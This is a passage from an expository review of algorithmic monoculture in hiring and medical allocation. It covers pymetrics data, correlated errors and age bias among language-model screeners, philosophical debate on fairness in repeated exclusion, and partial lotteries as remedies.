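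Unanimous rejection is stronger evidence that a person is unqualified if the models use different information, such as insurance claims in one and laboratory results in another, and if their labels measure what the decision-maker cares about. Searching specifically for an accurate model that selects the person, and finding none, is more informative than seeing a thousand retrained copies reject them, but the search still can't reveal that a relevant feature is missing from the data.

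The most direct way to test whether the models' shared rejections are correct is to follow up some of the people they all rejected. If two in 100 turn out to be qualified, the models' agreement is fairly reliable, but if 15 do, the models are wrongly rejecting many of the same people. Hospitals can often run this test, but employers usually can't because of selective labels: they see job performance only for the people they hire.

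## Repeated rejection in hiring data and among language models

A company that screens applicants for many employers can see whether the same people are rejected repeatedly, even without knowing how they would have performed. Early research on repeated rejection did not use such records. Bommasani and co-authors ran their 2022 tests on standard fairness datasets, and the 2023 study *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* compared several deployed systems on the same cases. In 2026, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* followed real applicants from one employer to the next.

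### One vendor and 156 employers

The records come from pymetrics, a company whose clients send job applicants to its website to play 12 or 16 games. The games measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. Between December 2018 and December 2022, about 3.4 million people submitted 4.2 million applications through the site for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Pymetrics trains each client's model on game results, using at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. An applicant's score, between 0 and 1, reflects how closely their play resembles that of existing staff. Applicants who score above 0.5 are recommended. On average, 58.2% of a position's applicants pass, or about 1,400 people. The researchers treat a lower score as a rejection because the average position attracts 2,404 applications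 and recruiters are unlikely to look at anyone the model did not recommend.

The researchers found 42 models that served more than one company, but the same model scored very few applicants at two employers. Most of the repeated rejections therefore came from different models. Those models still shared inputs, because twelve of the games were the same for every position and applicants could play them only once every 330 days. If someone applied for five jobs in six months, five models scored the same performance on those games.

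### How much repeated rejection chance would produce

The researchers compared the records with a baseline of independent decisions. Suppose one employer rejects 40% of its applicants and another rejects 50%. If the two decisions are unrelated, 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the people who apply to both will be rejected by both, 30% will be accepted by both, and the other 50% will be accepted by only one. If 30% were actually rejected by both, the excess over the baseline is ten percentage points.

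With more employers, the number of passes follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses where each coin can have a different bias. Since applicants choose different positions, the researchers calculated the distribution for each person's list and averaged the results.

Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected for all four. If each position independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the figure would be about 3%. Among people who applied for ten, 4% were rejected for all ten, compared with about one in 6,000 under the same simplified calculation. The researchers' baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rate of rejection for every position exceeded that baseline for every number of applications they examined.

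The 4% figure represents only about 21 people, because just 522 applicants applied for exactly ten positions. The result for four positions is firmer because it covers 35,712 applicants, of whom about 3,600 were rejected every time. People who find a job usually stop applying, so frequent applicants may include an unusually large share of those whom the models reject. This could push both observed rates above the baseline even if the models were unrelated.

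Repeated disadvantage can also fall on groups. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, and American regulators may investigate when it is below 0.8. Among individual positions with enough data, about 11% had a ratio for Black applicants that was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin. Nearly a third of Black applicants had applied for at least one of these positions. The calculation covers only the minority of applicants who reported their race.

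### The comparison with 108 large firms

The researchers reanalysed an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters to find out whether ordinary hiring also produces excess rejection. Between 2019 and 2021, the economists sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large American companies, and the companies responded to about a quarter of the applications. In the reanalysis, the researchers treated applications as coming from the same person if they matched on name, race, gender and several other characteristics.

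These results were close to what would be expected if companies had decided independently. Among invented people with two applications, 58.2% heard nothing from either company, compared with an expected 57.7%. The observed and expected rates were 28.9% and 33.3% with four applications, and 3.2% and 6.4% with ten, though only 124 invented people had ten. A statistical test found no significant difference overall.

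The share of people rejected in all ten applications is nearly the same in the two datasets, 3.2% among the 108 companies and 4% at pymetrics. But the companies rejected about three quarters of applications, while the pymetrics models rejected about two fifths, so far fewer people should have been rejected all ten times at pymetrics. Comparing the raw rates with the baseline shows this difference.

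The researchers suggest that the excess may be a distinctive feature of centralised algorithmic assessment. The experiment gives this only modest support, because Kline and colleagues designed the résumés to be equally appealing to each employer, which left employers little to agree about. Real applicants differ in skill and experience, so employers that share no tools would still tend to reject the weaker ones. A better comparison would follow real people who applied to companies with unrelated screening methods. Jo and colleagues argue more generally that the choice of null model, or baseline, can change the conclusion.

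### Whether more applications would have helped

The people who failed everywhere might have applied for the wrong jobs. To test this, the researchers asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through all 495 of its applicable models. Because the company had changed its systems over the years, only 939 applicants got results. Each of them got recommendations from at least 52 of the 495 models, or about 11%.

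But few people apply for hundreds of jobs. If the least favoured applicant picked ten of the 495 models at random, all ten would reject them about a third of the time. With 25 models, all would reject them about 6% of the time.

The researchers also simulated a more realistic job search. If two people had applied to the same position, the researchers assumed that each might also consider the other's positions. This raised the average number of models available to an applicant from 1.23 to 145. They then drew a fixed number of models at random from each applicant's options. The share of applicants whom no model recommended first fell below 0.1% at 25 applications, compared with ten if the models' decisions were independent. A recommendation only means that a recruiter will see the application, so getting an interview would take even more applications.

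Since 0.1% of 939 people is about one person, the exact figure of 25 depends on a few of the least favoured applicants. But the simulation started from a random sample, so it did not depend on who had chosen to keep applying. This strengthens the case that the models reject the same people more often than unrelated models would.

### From different jobs to the same task

The pymetrics models are not a Rashomon set, because they select people for jobs as different as warehouse work and financial analysis. Some disagreement between them is desirable, since a person may suit one job and not another. The researchers also had no independent measure of the models' accuracy or the applicants' ability, so they could not tell whether the people who were rejected everywhere would have done any of the jobs well.

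The study is therefore good evidence of repeated rejection by different models from one vendor, but only indirect evidence about equally accurate models for one job. If models for different jobs agree this much, models trained on the same games for the same job would probably agree more. The finding that every applicant passed somewhere is less likely to hold for a single job, because it may depend on the variety of jobs.

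Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, come closer to testing a Rashomon set. They gave six prediction tasks to 50 language models, ranging from open models with one billion parameters to the leading commercial systems of the time. According to the study's code repository, socialfoundations' *Monoculture and Multiplicity*, they kept only models whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best. One task was to predict a person's income from census answers such as age, schooling, occupation and hours worked.

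Gorecki and Hardt examined whether the models behaved like a single decision-maker, so that a person rejected by one would be rejected by all. They found that such systematic exclusion was rare, although the models were similar to one another. They also tried four versions of the prompt, the text that presents the case to the model, and found that a single model's predictions varied somewhat from one version to another. Two employers that use the same language model may therefore reach different decisions about an applicant if they describe the applicant differently.

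This is encouraging evidence about near-equal models, but two choices in the test's design favored that result. The tolerance of five percentage points is five times as wide as the one Marx and colleagues used for recidivism, so it admits more varied models. The example commands in the repository also fit a cut-off score for each model instead of limiting the number of places.

### When language models fill a limited number of places

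Exclusion was much more common when researchers limited the number of places. For *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms that all advertised the same job. Each firm picked one of the models at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that model rated highest.

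If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the share with no interview from any of n firms would have been about 0.75^n, or 0.3% with 20 firms. With language models, the share was about 20%, and if all 20 firms had used the same model, it would have been 75%. Using different models therefore gave interviews to most of the applicants a single model would have excluded, but it still left out far more people than random rankings would have. Some firms also picked the same model by chance, since 20 random picks from 20 models yield about 13 different ones on average.

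Many of the excluded applicants may have been poor matches for the job. To separate shared mistakes from shared good judgement, Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the résumé and job pairs and measured how far each model's rating was from theirs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65. Part of this correlation could come from mistakes in the human ratings, because if a person underrates a résumé, every model that rates it correctly will seem to overrate it. But the researchers also found shared errors in multiple-choice tests, which have definite answers. In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

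More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors in all three of the study's datasets, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers. Firms that each choose one of the most accurate models may therefore get less variety than firms that choose at random.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested how language models choose between two candidates for one interview. They generated 760 pairs of short candidate profiles across 76 occupations, using patterns in real job and career data. For one candidate in each pair, they varied the name and graduation date to suggest different races, genders and ages. They asked ten open language models from different developers to choose a candidate 20 times for each version of a pair, and listed each candidate first in half the trials.

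A candidate counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more than half the time. If each model's preference were an independent coin toss, this would happen to about 1% of candidates. It happened to 5.6% with base models, which have learned only to continue text, and to 17.3% with post-trained versions of the same models, which developers had trained further to be useful assistants.

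Much of this increase may reflect better judgement. How well each candidate's skills, past job title and degree matched the vacancy explained 16.5% of the variation in the post-trained models' choices, up from 9.3% for the base models. But the post-trained models also shared a preference for younger candidates. They excluded 20.1% of candidates over 40 and 14.5% of younger candidates with otherwise identical profiles, so differences in skill cannot explain the gap.

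The models in this experiment had at most 35 billion parameters and saw only brief profiles. Every model also compared each candidate with the same rival, whereas a real applicant faces different competitors at different firms. A candidate whom all ten models rejected in favor of one stronger rival might be chosen over another.

### Why a pass mark and scarce places can give opposite answers

A person's chance of failing everywhere depends on how decision-makers turn scores into choices, even if the scores stay the same. Suppose three models score five applicants as follows:

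| Applicant | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Ben | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Chloe | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Dev | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Ewa | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

With a pass mark of 0.50, no one is rejected by every model. If there are only two places, Amira always gets one, and the other goes to Ben or Chloe. Dev and Ewa never get a place because their scores vary only around 0.50, well below what they would need to finish in the top two.

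Conversely, a strict pass mark can exclude people whom the top-k rule would select. With a pass mark of 0.87, only Amira passes under any of the three models, though Ben and Chloe would each get one of two available places under at least one. Such exclusions matter for rare outcomes, where even the people at highest risk may score below 0.50.

Low selection rates can also guarantee that some applicants are rejected by every model. If m models each select a share s of the applicants, together they select at most a share ms, so at least 1 − ms of the applicants are rejected by all of them. For example, ten models that each select 5% together leave out at least half the applicants. When each model passes 58.2%, as at pymetrics, two models could in principle be enough for every applicant to pass at least one.

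The selection rule helps explain why the findings differ. The pymetrics simulation and the code for Gorecki and Hardt's study use cut-offs, and every model rejected the same person never in the first and rarely in the second. With fixed numbers of places, about 20% of applicants in the simulation by Kim and colleagues never got an interview, and 15% to 30% of qualified patients in the hospital experiment never got one of 250 places. The selection rule cannot explain the whole difference, because the studies also used different tasks and different numbers of models, and an applicant with 495 chances is much more likely to succeed at least once than an applicant with 20.

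Employers can also create scarcity by interviewing only some of the applicants who pass. Some pymetrics clients receive applicants sorted into five tiers instead of two. If a client interviews only the top tier, an applicant who narrowly passes has no better chance of an interview than one who fails.

The pymetrics models produce scores, so the company could rerun the simulation with a limited number of places. It would rank the 939 applicants under each of the 495 models, select the top 5% each time, and count the applicants no model selected. The researchers' access to the data ended on December 31, 2025, so an independent team would need a new agreement to do this.

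## Is it unfair if the same qualified people are always rejected?

Creel and Hellman argue that an employer that turns down a good applicant by mistake has not necessarily wronged anyone. They give the example of a manager who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces. The rule is silly and makes the firm miss out on good staff. But an applicant who complained that the rule was silly would be claiming that the firm owes it to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman find no reason to believe in such a duty. They allow exceptions, such as racial discrimination or a broken promise about how the firm would choose.

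Their objection starts when many employers exclude the same person. It has four steps:

1. Exclusion from a whole area of opportunity, such as paid work or credit, seriously harms a person's life.
2. A selection method that causes such harm needs a justification.
3. The employers' justification is that the method helps them choose well.
4. Employers could choose about as well without excluding the same people every time.

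Creel and Hellman rely on other philosophers for the first step. Someone shut out of work everywhere may be unable to develop a proper range of abilities, which concerns Amartya Sen, or may lack the real freedom that Joseph Raz values. The person may also be among the worst-off, to whom John Rawls gives priority, or at the bottom of the kind of social hierarchy that Elizabeth Anderson opposes. Creel and Hellman don't attempt a full defence of this step, which they say would take an article or a book. The step is plausible for work and credit, but it weakens as the good being denied becomes less important or as more employers remain open to the person.

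The second step also applies to accurate methods. Creel and Hellman call a method arbitrary if it serves the decision-maker's aims badly, and Jain and colleagues note that a model from the Rashomon set cannot be arbitrary in this sense. If a thousand good models reject a patient, any objection the patient makes must therefore be to the repeated rejection or to having their claim to a place overridden.

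Michael Kearns and his co-authors, whom Creel and Hellman quote, doubt that such a complaint makes sense. They argue that any imperfect classifier could be accused of unfairness to the group of people it misclassifies. Creel and Hellman agree that misclassifying this group once is not unfair, but they object to misclassifying its members persistently, even if the group has only one member.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) supports the first step with Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, the narrow places through which people must pass to reach opportunities. It retells a thought experiment by Bernard Williams about a society in which warriors receive all the good things and a contest at age sixteen decides who becomes a warrior. Even if every child had the same training, a child with a gift for writing or craft could not use it to get those good things,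 and a single contest would overlook some talented fighters. For Fishkin, a bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get around. A severe bottleneck can be objectionable even if the test itself is sensible.

### Claims to a scarce good

Jain, Creel and Wilson base their case on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. Broome defines a claim as a reason to give a person something because it is owed to them. Need, merit and desert can all create claims. In *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, Wintein and Heilmann (2024) condense the theory into the single rule that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. In their example, Romeo owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40. The two claims are equally strong, so Romeo should pay half of each debt, 10 to Abram and 30 to Benvolio.

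When people have competing claims to something that cannot be divided, such as a kidney, Broome proposes a lottery, because a chance of receiving it gives each person a "surrogate satisfaction" of their claim. People with equal claims should get equal chances. Broome thinks it implausible that someone whose claim is only slightly weaker should get no chance at all, so each person's chance should be proportional to the strength of their claim.

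Suppose one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with the kidney, another has a 49% chance, and these chances measure the strength of their claims to it. The top-k rule always gives the kidney to the first patient, while Broome's weighted lottery gives it to the second 49% of the time. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that weighted lotteries can be very unfair, and Jain, Creel and Wilson adapt his objection to patients with survival chances of 99% and 1%. If the patient with the 1% chance won, the other would have a serious grievance.

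The lottery reduces the expected number of lives saved by 0.0098 in both cases. In the first, the chance that the kidney saves someone falls from 0.51 to 0.51² + 0.49² ≈ 0.50, and in the second it falls from 0.99 to 0.99² + 0.01² ≈ 0.98. Hooker's objection therefore concerns the rare draw in which someone with a very weak claim wins over someone with a very strong one, not the average loss from lotteries. Jain, Creel and Wilson respond by keeping the strongest and weakest claims out of the lottery.

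For Broome, fairness is purely a matter of how people fare relative to one another. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that candidates who all receive the same amount, even nothing, have been treated perfectly fairly. A hospital could therefore satisfy his theory by closing its programme. But Broome accepts that other reasons can outweigh fairness. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that one should still save the five. Even if the top-k rule is unfair to some qualified patients, it doesn't follow that the hospital should abandon it.

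Wintein and Heilmann think that fairness also depends on whether each person gets what they are owed, regardless of what others get. If Abram is owed 20, paying him 10 is unfair to him whatever happens to Benvolio. Similarly, if sick patients have absolute claims to care, every patient without a place gets less than they are owed. But this doesn't help us choose between equal-utility allocations, because they all give places to the same number of qualified patients. Any argument against always choosing the same patients therefore has to be based on comparisons between patients.

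### Juan's complaint

Creel makes a further argument in an unpublished manuscript, which the philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan report in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. The argument relies on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that a system is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles behind it. Creel holds that people whom a shared algorithm excludes everywhere could reasonably reject the arrangement, provided that a feasible and cheap alternative would reduce the exclusion and not merely move it to other people.

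The argument can be applied to the earlier example of ten qualified applicants and eight places. An employer who picks one of the nine models at random gives Juan no chance and each of the other nine people about an 89% chance. A lottery among all ten would give everyone an 80% chance, so the others would each lose about nine percentage points and Juan would gain 80. Contractualists generally compare complaints one person at a time instead of adding them up, and on that comparison Juan's is by far the strongest. This application is an inference from Creel's argument, and it assumes that the employer can tell who the ten qualified people are.

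Giving priority to the worst-off leads to the same result if the choice is repeated. Over ten rounds, the employer rejects qualified people 20 times under either method. With the nine models, Juan receives ten of those rejections, and the others average about one each. With the lottery, everyone averages two, and the chance that Juan is rejected all ten times is about one in ten million.

### The same number of jobs

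Hedden and Raghavan reject every version of the exclusion argument they consider. Their main objection is that when the number of jobs is fixed, using different algorithms changes who goes without a job, but not how many people do.

They illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one person. Firm 1 chooses first. If both firms use the same ranking, C is left without a job only when ranked last, which happens in two of the six possible rankings.

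If each firm has its own ranking, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. C can miss out in either of two ways:

- Firm 1 ranks A first, which it does in two rankings, and Firm 2 prefers B to C, which it does in three. That makes six pairs.
- Firm 1 ranks B first, again in two rankings, and Firm 2 prefers A to C, again in three. That makes another six.

C is therefore jobless in 12 of the 36 pairs, or one third, the same proportion as with a shared ranking. In eight of those 12, at least one firm does not rank C last. Someone can be jobless even when every firm ranks them second, because each firm may have a different favourite.

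The equal chances depend on treating every ranking as equally likely. Even without that assumption, the numbers stay equal, because two people get jobs and one does not, however biased or similar the two rankings are.

Hedden and Raghavan make the same point about groups. Suppose there are 100 candidates for 90 jobs. If nothing is known about the rankings, one shared algorithm and 90 separate ones are equally likely to leave out every member of some group of ten. The separate algorithms are unlikely all to rank the group at the bottom, but they can leave out the whole group without any of them ranking it there. The risk is higher with a shared algorithm if every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, and higher with separate algorithms if none does.

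This objection defeats any argument that relies on diverse algorithms putting more people into work. It also casts doubt on whether the alternative meets Creel's requirement to do more than shift exclusion from one person to another. If an employer replaced the nine models with a tenth that selected Juan but always rejected Alice, Alice would have the same complaint Juan had. A lottery among the ten models would leave nobody with that complaint, although two people would still miss out each time.

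### Unequal merit and extreme chances

Hedden and Raghavan consider the version about chances separately. A shared algorithm might give each person a chance of either 0 or 1, while diverse algorithms give most people a chance in between. They first reply that neither outcome is inevitable, because a shared algorithm can include randomness, and a set of fixed algorithms gives everyone a chance of 0 or 1 once the order in which firms hire is settled.

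They also deny that job candidates are like Broome's equal claimants. Some candidates are better qualified than others, and perhaps fairness requires giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. They point out that Broome's only argument for weighted lotteries is that he finds the alternative implausible.

Their last reply accepts Broome's theory for the sake of argument. Suppose fairness requires a 90% chance for one candidate and 10% for another. A system that always picks the first is off by 10 percentage points for each, while a system that gives both 50% is off by 40. Extreme chances can therefore be closer to the fair distribution than intermediate ones.

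Whether this reply works depends on how unequal the claims are. With two candidates and one place, always choosing the stronger candidate is closer to the fair distribution than an even lottery only if that candidate's fair chance is above 75%, meaning their claim is more than three times as strong. If the claims are equal, always choosing the same person is as far from the fair distribution as possible. The critics' natural answer is that the patients in the hospital experiment who later fell ill were equally qualified and so had equal claims. This answer is an inference from Broome's rule and Jain and colleagues' definition of "qualified", which treats all qualified patients alike.

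The answer depends on whether a patient's claim to a place rests on the facts or on the hospital's evidence. If two qualified patients have scores of 0.15 and 0.60, the hospital has much better reason to think the second is qualified. If claims depend on the facts, the two patients have equal claims, but the hospital cannot know this. If claims depend on the evidence, the second patient's claim is four times as strong, and a weighted lottery for one place would give the first patient a 20% chance. Always choosing the second patient would then be closer to fair than tossing a coin, though it would still wrongly give the first no chance.

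Creel and Hellman face the same choice between facts and evidence when they define arbitrariness. They judge a lender by the evidence it had, because a duty based on the facts could require it to act against that evidence. If the same reasoning applies to claims, the patient who scores 0.15 has a weaker case but still has one. Jain, Creel and Wilson add that the evidence itself is unreliable, since a person may get a low score because the few similar people in the data happened to have weak claims. Jain and her coauthors suggest that always acting on such a score is a kind of stereotyping.

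### The same people, year after year

A single round of hiring leaves out as many people when employers share an algorithm as when they use separate ones, but a shared algorithm may exclude the same people for longer. Hedden and Raghavan imagine jobs that last a year, after which everyone applies again. If the shared ranking never changed, the same people would be jobless every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work, and that separate algorithms can be just as rigid.

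In one of their examples, Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. The next year, both firms reverse their rankings and again hire A and C, so B is rejected both times. If the firms had shared a ranking and reversed it, the candidate rejected in the first year would have been hired in the second.

With separate rankings, who gets rejected can also depend on the order in which the firms hire. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them A, C, B. If Firm 1 goes first, it hires A and Firm 2 hires C, so B is left out. If Firm 2 goes first, it hires A and Firm 1 hires B, so C is left out.

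The hiring order matters in only six of the 36 pairs, those where the firms share a first choice but differ on the second. In the other 30, fixed rankings leave out the same person every year, whichever firm hires first. Using different algorithms therefore does little to prevent lasting exclusion, even when the algorithms have nothing in common. Models of nearly equal accuracy that choose mostly the same people would do even less.

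Hedden and Raghavan conclude that nobody has shown that diverse algorithms spread jobs more evenly over time. Their conclusion is about what causes lasting exclusion and leaves open how bad that exclusion is. Creel and Hellman had already argued that if some errors are unavoidable, it is better to distribute them than to concentrate them. Jain, Creel and Wilson give part of the reason. Someone who gets one opportunity often becomes a stronger candidate for the next, so an early rejection can lead to later ones.

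Hedden and Raghavan note an opposing effect. When claims to a good rest on need, receiving it usually weakens a person's claim to receive it again, so the same people will not always have the strongest claims. Which effect is stronger depends on what the algorithm scores. A model that scores work experience favours people who were selected last year, while one that scores need may favour those who were rejected.

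Another reply, by inference, is that rejecting one person ten times may do more total harm than rejecting ten people once each, because savings run out and career gaps grow. This is plausible for jobs and loans. It is less clear for a treatment that every patient needs this year, where missing one round may cause most of the harm, and it does not apply to a kidney that a patient needs only once.

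### Being considered and being hired

Many hiring algorithms decide only whose application a recruiter reads. In a manuscript on this stage, Creel holds that only people considered by a human have had a chance at the job. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to saying that a team that misses the playoffs never had a chance at the championship. They concede that an interview can bring confidence and practice, and that being considered by a human might be good in itself, but they think such consideration is often worth little without a job.

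They then set screening aside and study hiring done entirely by algorithms. They reason that if this extreme form of monoculture is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too. This reasoning overlooks that people leave the pool when they take a job but can accept interviews from every firm.

Suppose 20 firms each interview 25 of the same 100 applicants. With one shared ranking, 25 people get 20 interviews each and 75 get none. If the firms spread their 500 interviews evenly, everyone gets five. The number of people considered can therefore change even if the number of jobs is fixed. This reply is an inference, but Hedden and Raghavan accept its principle for film awards. One actor can win every award, and they agree that a shared ranking would probably exclude more actors than separate rankings would.

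Screening can also affect how many jobs are filled. If 30 firms with one vacancy each all interviewed the same 25 people, at least five vacancies would stay open until the firms looked further. Hedden and Raghavan mention this congestion as a small caveat to their claim about numbers.

A drawback of diverse screening is that the second chances it creates may go mostly to people who can afford to keep applying. When firms screen differently, people who send more applications do better, and Hedden and Raghavan observe that these people tend to be wealthier.

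### Whether diverse algorithms choose better people

Employers might have a reason of their own to avoid a shared algorithm. In a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own algorithm or a more accurate shared one. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two people hired are better on average if both firms use their own. This is because the second firm to hire repeats the mistakes in the shared ranking, when an independent ranking would have added new information.

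In Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg's (2024) model, each of many firms gives a candidate a score equal to the candidate's true value plus an independent random error. A candidate gets a job if at least one score clears a common cut-off. As the number of firms grows, the probability that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 1. With enough firms, every candidate gets a very lucky score from at least one of them, and each candidate's largest error is about equal, so differences in true value determine who gets a job. This holds only if very large errors are rare enough. If they are too common, a single extreme error can determine whether a candidate gets a job, and in the limit every candidate has the same chance.

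Hedden and Raghavan answer that one algorithm could use all this information at once. They simulated 1,000 candidates whose true values had a standard deviation of 1, with errors of 0.5. An ensemble that averaged the firms' scores into one shared ranking chose the best candidates. Separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did somewhat worse.

The gains from diversity and from averaging both depend on the models' errors being independent. Averaging 25 scores with independent errors cuts an error of 0.5 to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of roughly 0.65 between language models from different companies. If errors are that correlated, the error of the average stays above 0.40 no matter how many scores are averaged. Models that share features and training data therefore offer much less of either gain.

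An ensemble also doesn't help a candidate whom only one firm rates highly. Suppose nine firms score a candidate at 0.40 and a tenth at 0.90. With a cut-off of 0.60, the tenth firm would hire the candidate, but the average is 0.45, so every firm using the average would reject them. A lone high score is usually too high, but when it is accurate, no firm hires the candidate and finds out. Hedden and Raghavan raise a separate doubt about whether ensembles are always practical, because someone would have to pay for the separate data collection and model building.

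The objection they find most compelling is that an employer whose algorithm always picks the candidate who looks best never discovers the algorithm's mistakes about the others. They prove that, in a simplified choice between two options, separate groups of decision-makers identify the better option more often over a long enough period than one group that shares all its information. In simulated hiring, separate algorithms also did better than an ordinary shared one, though an ensemble lost less value than either. Employers therefore have a practical reason to care about people whom every model rejects, because each rejection removes a chance to find out that the models were wrong.

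### With and without a fixed number of places

When the number of places is not fixed, as with interviews, awards and pass marks, the fixed-number objection does not apply, and the first question is how many people a shared method shuts out. Diverse methods can give more people a chance without taking away anyone's only chance, so Creel and Hellman's argument needs little beyond its first step, that the exclusion does serious harm. Hedden and Raghavan consider loans and university places closer to jobs, because lenders have limited funds and a student attends one university at a time. *Algorithmic Pluralism* does not take such limits as given, and argues that a society can create more paths to a good life instead of only dividing up the existing ones.

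Some decisions involve no competition, as when a court can find one defendant innocent without having to convict another. Jain, Creel and Wilson hold that randomising verdicts would be unfair because each defendant is owed an accurate judgement rather than a share of the acquittals. The remedy for repeated errors in such cases is to correct them, since spreading them over more people would wrong those people too.

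The hospital has 250 places for 320 qualified patients, so at least 70 must miss out, and the argument is about how those rejections should be distributed. Its strongest premise is that it is worse for one person to miss out every time than for several people to take turns. Hedden and Raghavan give little reason to reject this when the choice is repeated and people's claims are about equally strong. The weakest premise is the fourth step, that the hospital could choose about as well while spreading the places more widely. Juan's employer could do so because it knew who the ten qualified applicants were, but a hospital has only its scores, and each place it moves to a low-scoring patient will probably go to someone who does not need it.

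## Lotteries, different models and better data as remedies

A hospital loses more by reassigning a place the further down the ranking the new patient is. Patients ranked 240th and 260th are about equally likely to need the programme, so a hospital with 250 places loses little by choosing between them at random. A place given to the patient ranked 700th will probably be wasted. Any remedy that keeps the same ranking can therefore reach lower-ranked patients only by wasting more places.

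### A lottery near the cut-off

The partial lottery, which Jain, Creel and Wilson proposed in 2024, confines chance to people near the cut-off. Jain and colleagues later tested it on the hospital data. Their version gives three quarters of the k places to the highest scores and fills the rest by a draw among the next 0.5k people. With 250 places, the hospital would proceed as follows:

1. It ranks the 1,000 patients by score and gives places to the top 187.
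2. It enters the next 125 patients, ranked 188 to 312, in a draw for the other 63 places.
3. It draws one name at a time. A patient's chance in each draw is their score divided by the total score of everyone still in the lottery.

Scores within this band are usually similar, so each of the 125 has roughly an even chance of a place. Under the top-k rule, the 63 with the highest scores would all have received a place and the other 62 would not.

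With 320 qualified patients, the lottery had a utility of 0.869, while the sampled models averaged 0.876, a difference of about two qualified patients in 250 places. The lottery's pairwise consistency was 0.94, compared with an average of 0.98 for the models. Giving 125 people even chances and the other 875 fixed results would produce the same consistency, so all the variation in the lottery's results comes from one narrow band of patients.

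Ten independent draws would all miss a given patient in that band only about once in 1,000 times, but ten hospitals that shared a single draw would all reject the same people. The patient ranked 313th has no chance however often the hospital repeats the lottery. One model misses about 101 qualified patients, and the lottery reaches only 62 people below the cut-off. Even if all 62 were qualified, about 39 of the 320 qualified patients (12%) would still never get a place. The sampled scoring formulas together left out 15%, so the lottery can improve on them only slightly.

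A wider lottery lowered utility to 0.834 and consistency to 0.88. The main version in the 2024 paper, which fills half the places by a draw among the next k people, gives the same consistency. With 250 places, that draw includes people down to rank 375. The wider lottery selected ten or eleven fewer qualified patients than the sampled models.

When Jain, Creel and Wilson allocated half the places by lottery among the next k people in the Swiss unemployment data, utility fell by only 0.8%. The Swiss models were much less accurate, so people just above and just below the cut-off had more similar outcomes. Lotteries reduce utility least where prediction is poor, and a strict ranking is also hardest to defend there.

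The same researchers simulated several decision-makers with slightly different estimates of each candidate's claim. There were places for a quarter of the candidates, and claims followed a normal distribution. With at least three decision-makers, a partial lottery that lowered expected utility by about 2% reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%. That share includes people with weak claims, so the result does not measure how many qualified people benefited.

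Jain and colleagues' results do not always support their claim that the partial lottery beats every method of sampling models on every fairness measure they used. With 250 places and 550 qualified patients, at least one sampling method matched or beat the lottery on each of the three measures: the illness ratio between selected Black and White patients, pairwise consistency, and the spread of ages.

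The claim also fails with 100 places. The lottery then fills 25 places from a pool of 50 people and has a consistency of about 0.975. When 550 patients were qualified, the scoring formulas were less consistent, at 0.94, probably because many patients had nearly equal high scores and the formulas ranked them differently. The size of the draw determines the lottery's consistency, while the consistency of sampled models depends on the data.

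### A lottery for everyone

A full weighted lottery gives every candidate some chance of selection. Jain and colleagues tested one that starts from each patient's logit, z, a model's raw output before conversion to a probability. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns this into a weight between 0 and 1. The hospital then draws names one at a time, with each remaining patient's chance proportional to their weight.

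Suppose three patients with weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 compete for two places. Their chances in the first draw are 50%, 33% and 17%. Their chances of getting a place in either draw are 85%, 73% and 42%. The first patient has three times the third's weight but only about twice the overall chance, because nobody can win more than one place. The procedure therefore satisfies Broome's rule of proportional chances in each draw but not over the whole selection.

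With 250 places and 550 qualified patients, the full lottery lowered utility from 0.952 to 0.898, which means 13 or 14 fewer qualified patients got places, and consistency fell to 0.73. If the weights added up to about 550, a patient with a weight of 0.15 would have roughly an 8% chance of a place in one round and a 58% chance of at least one place in ten independent rounds. But if the weights are accurate, 85 of every 100 such patients are unqualified, and the lottery gives them the same chance as the 15 who are qualified.

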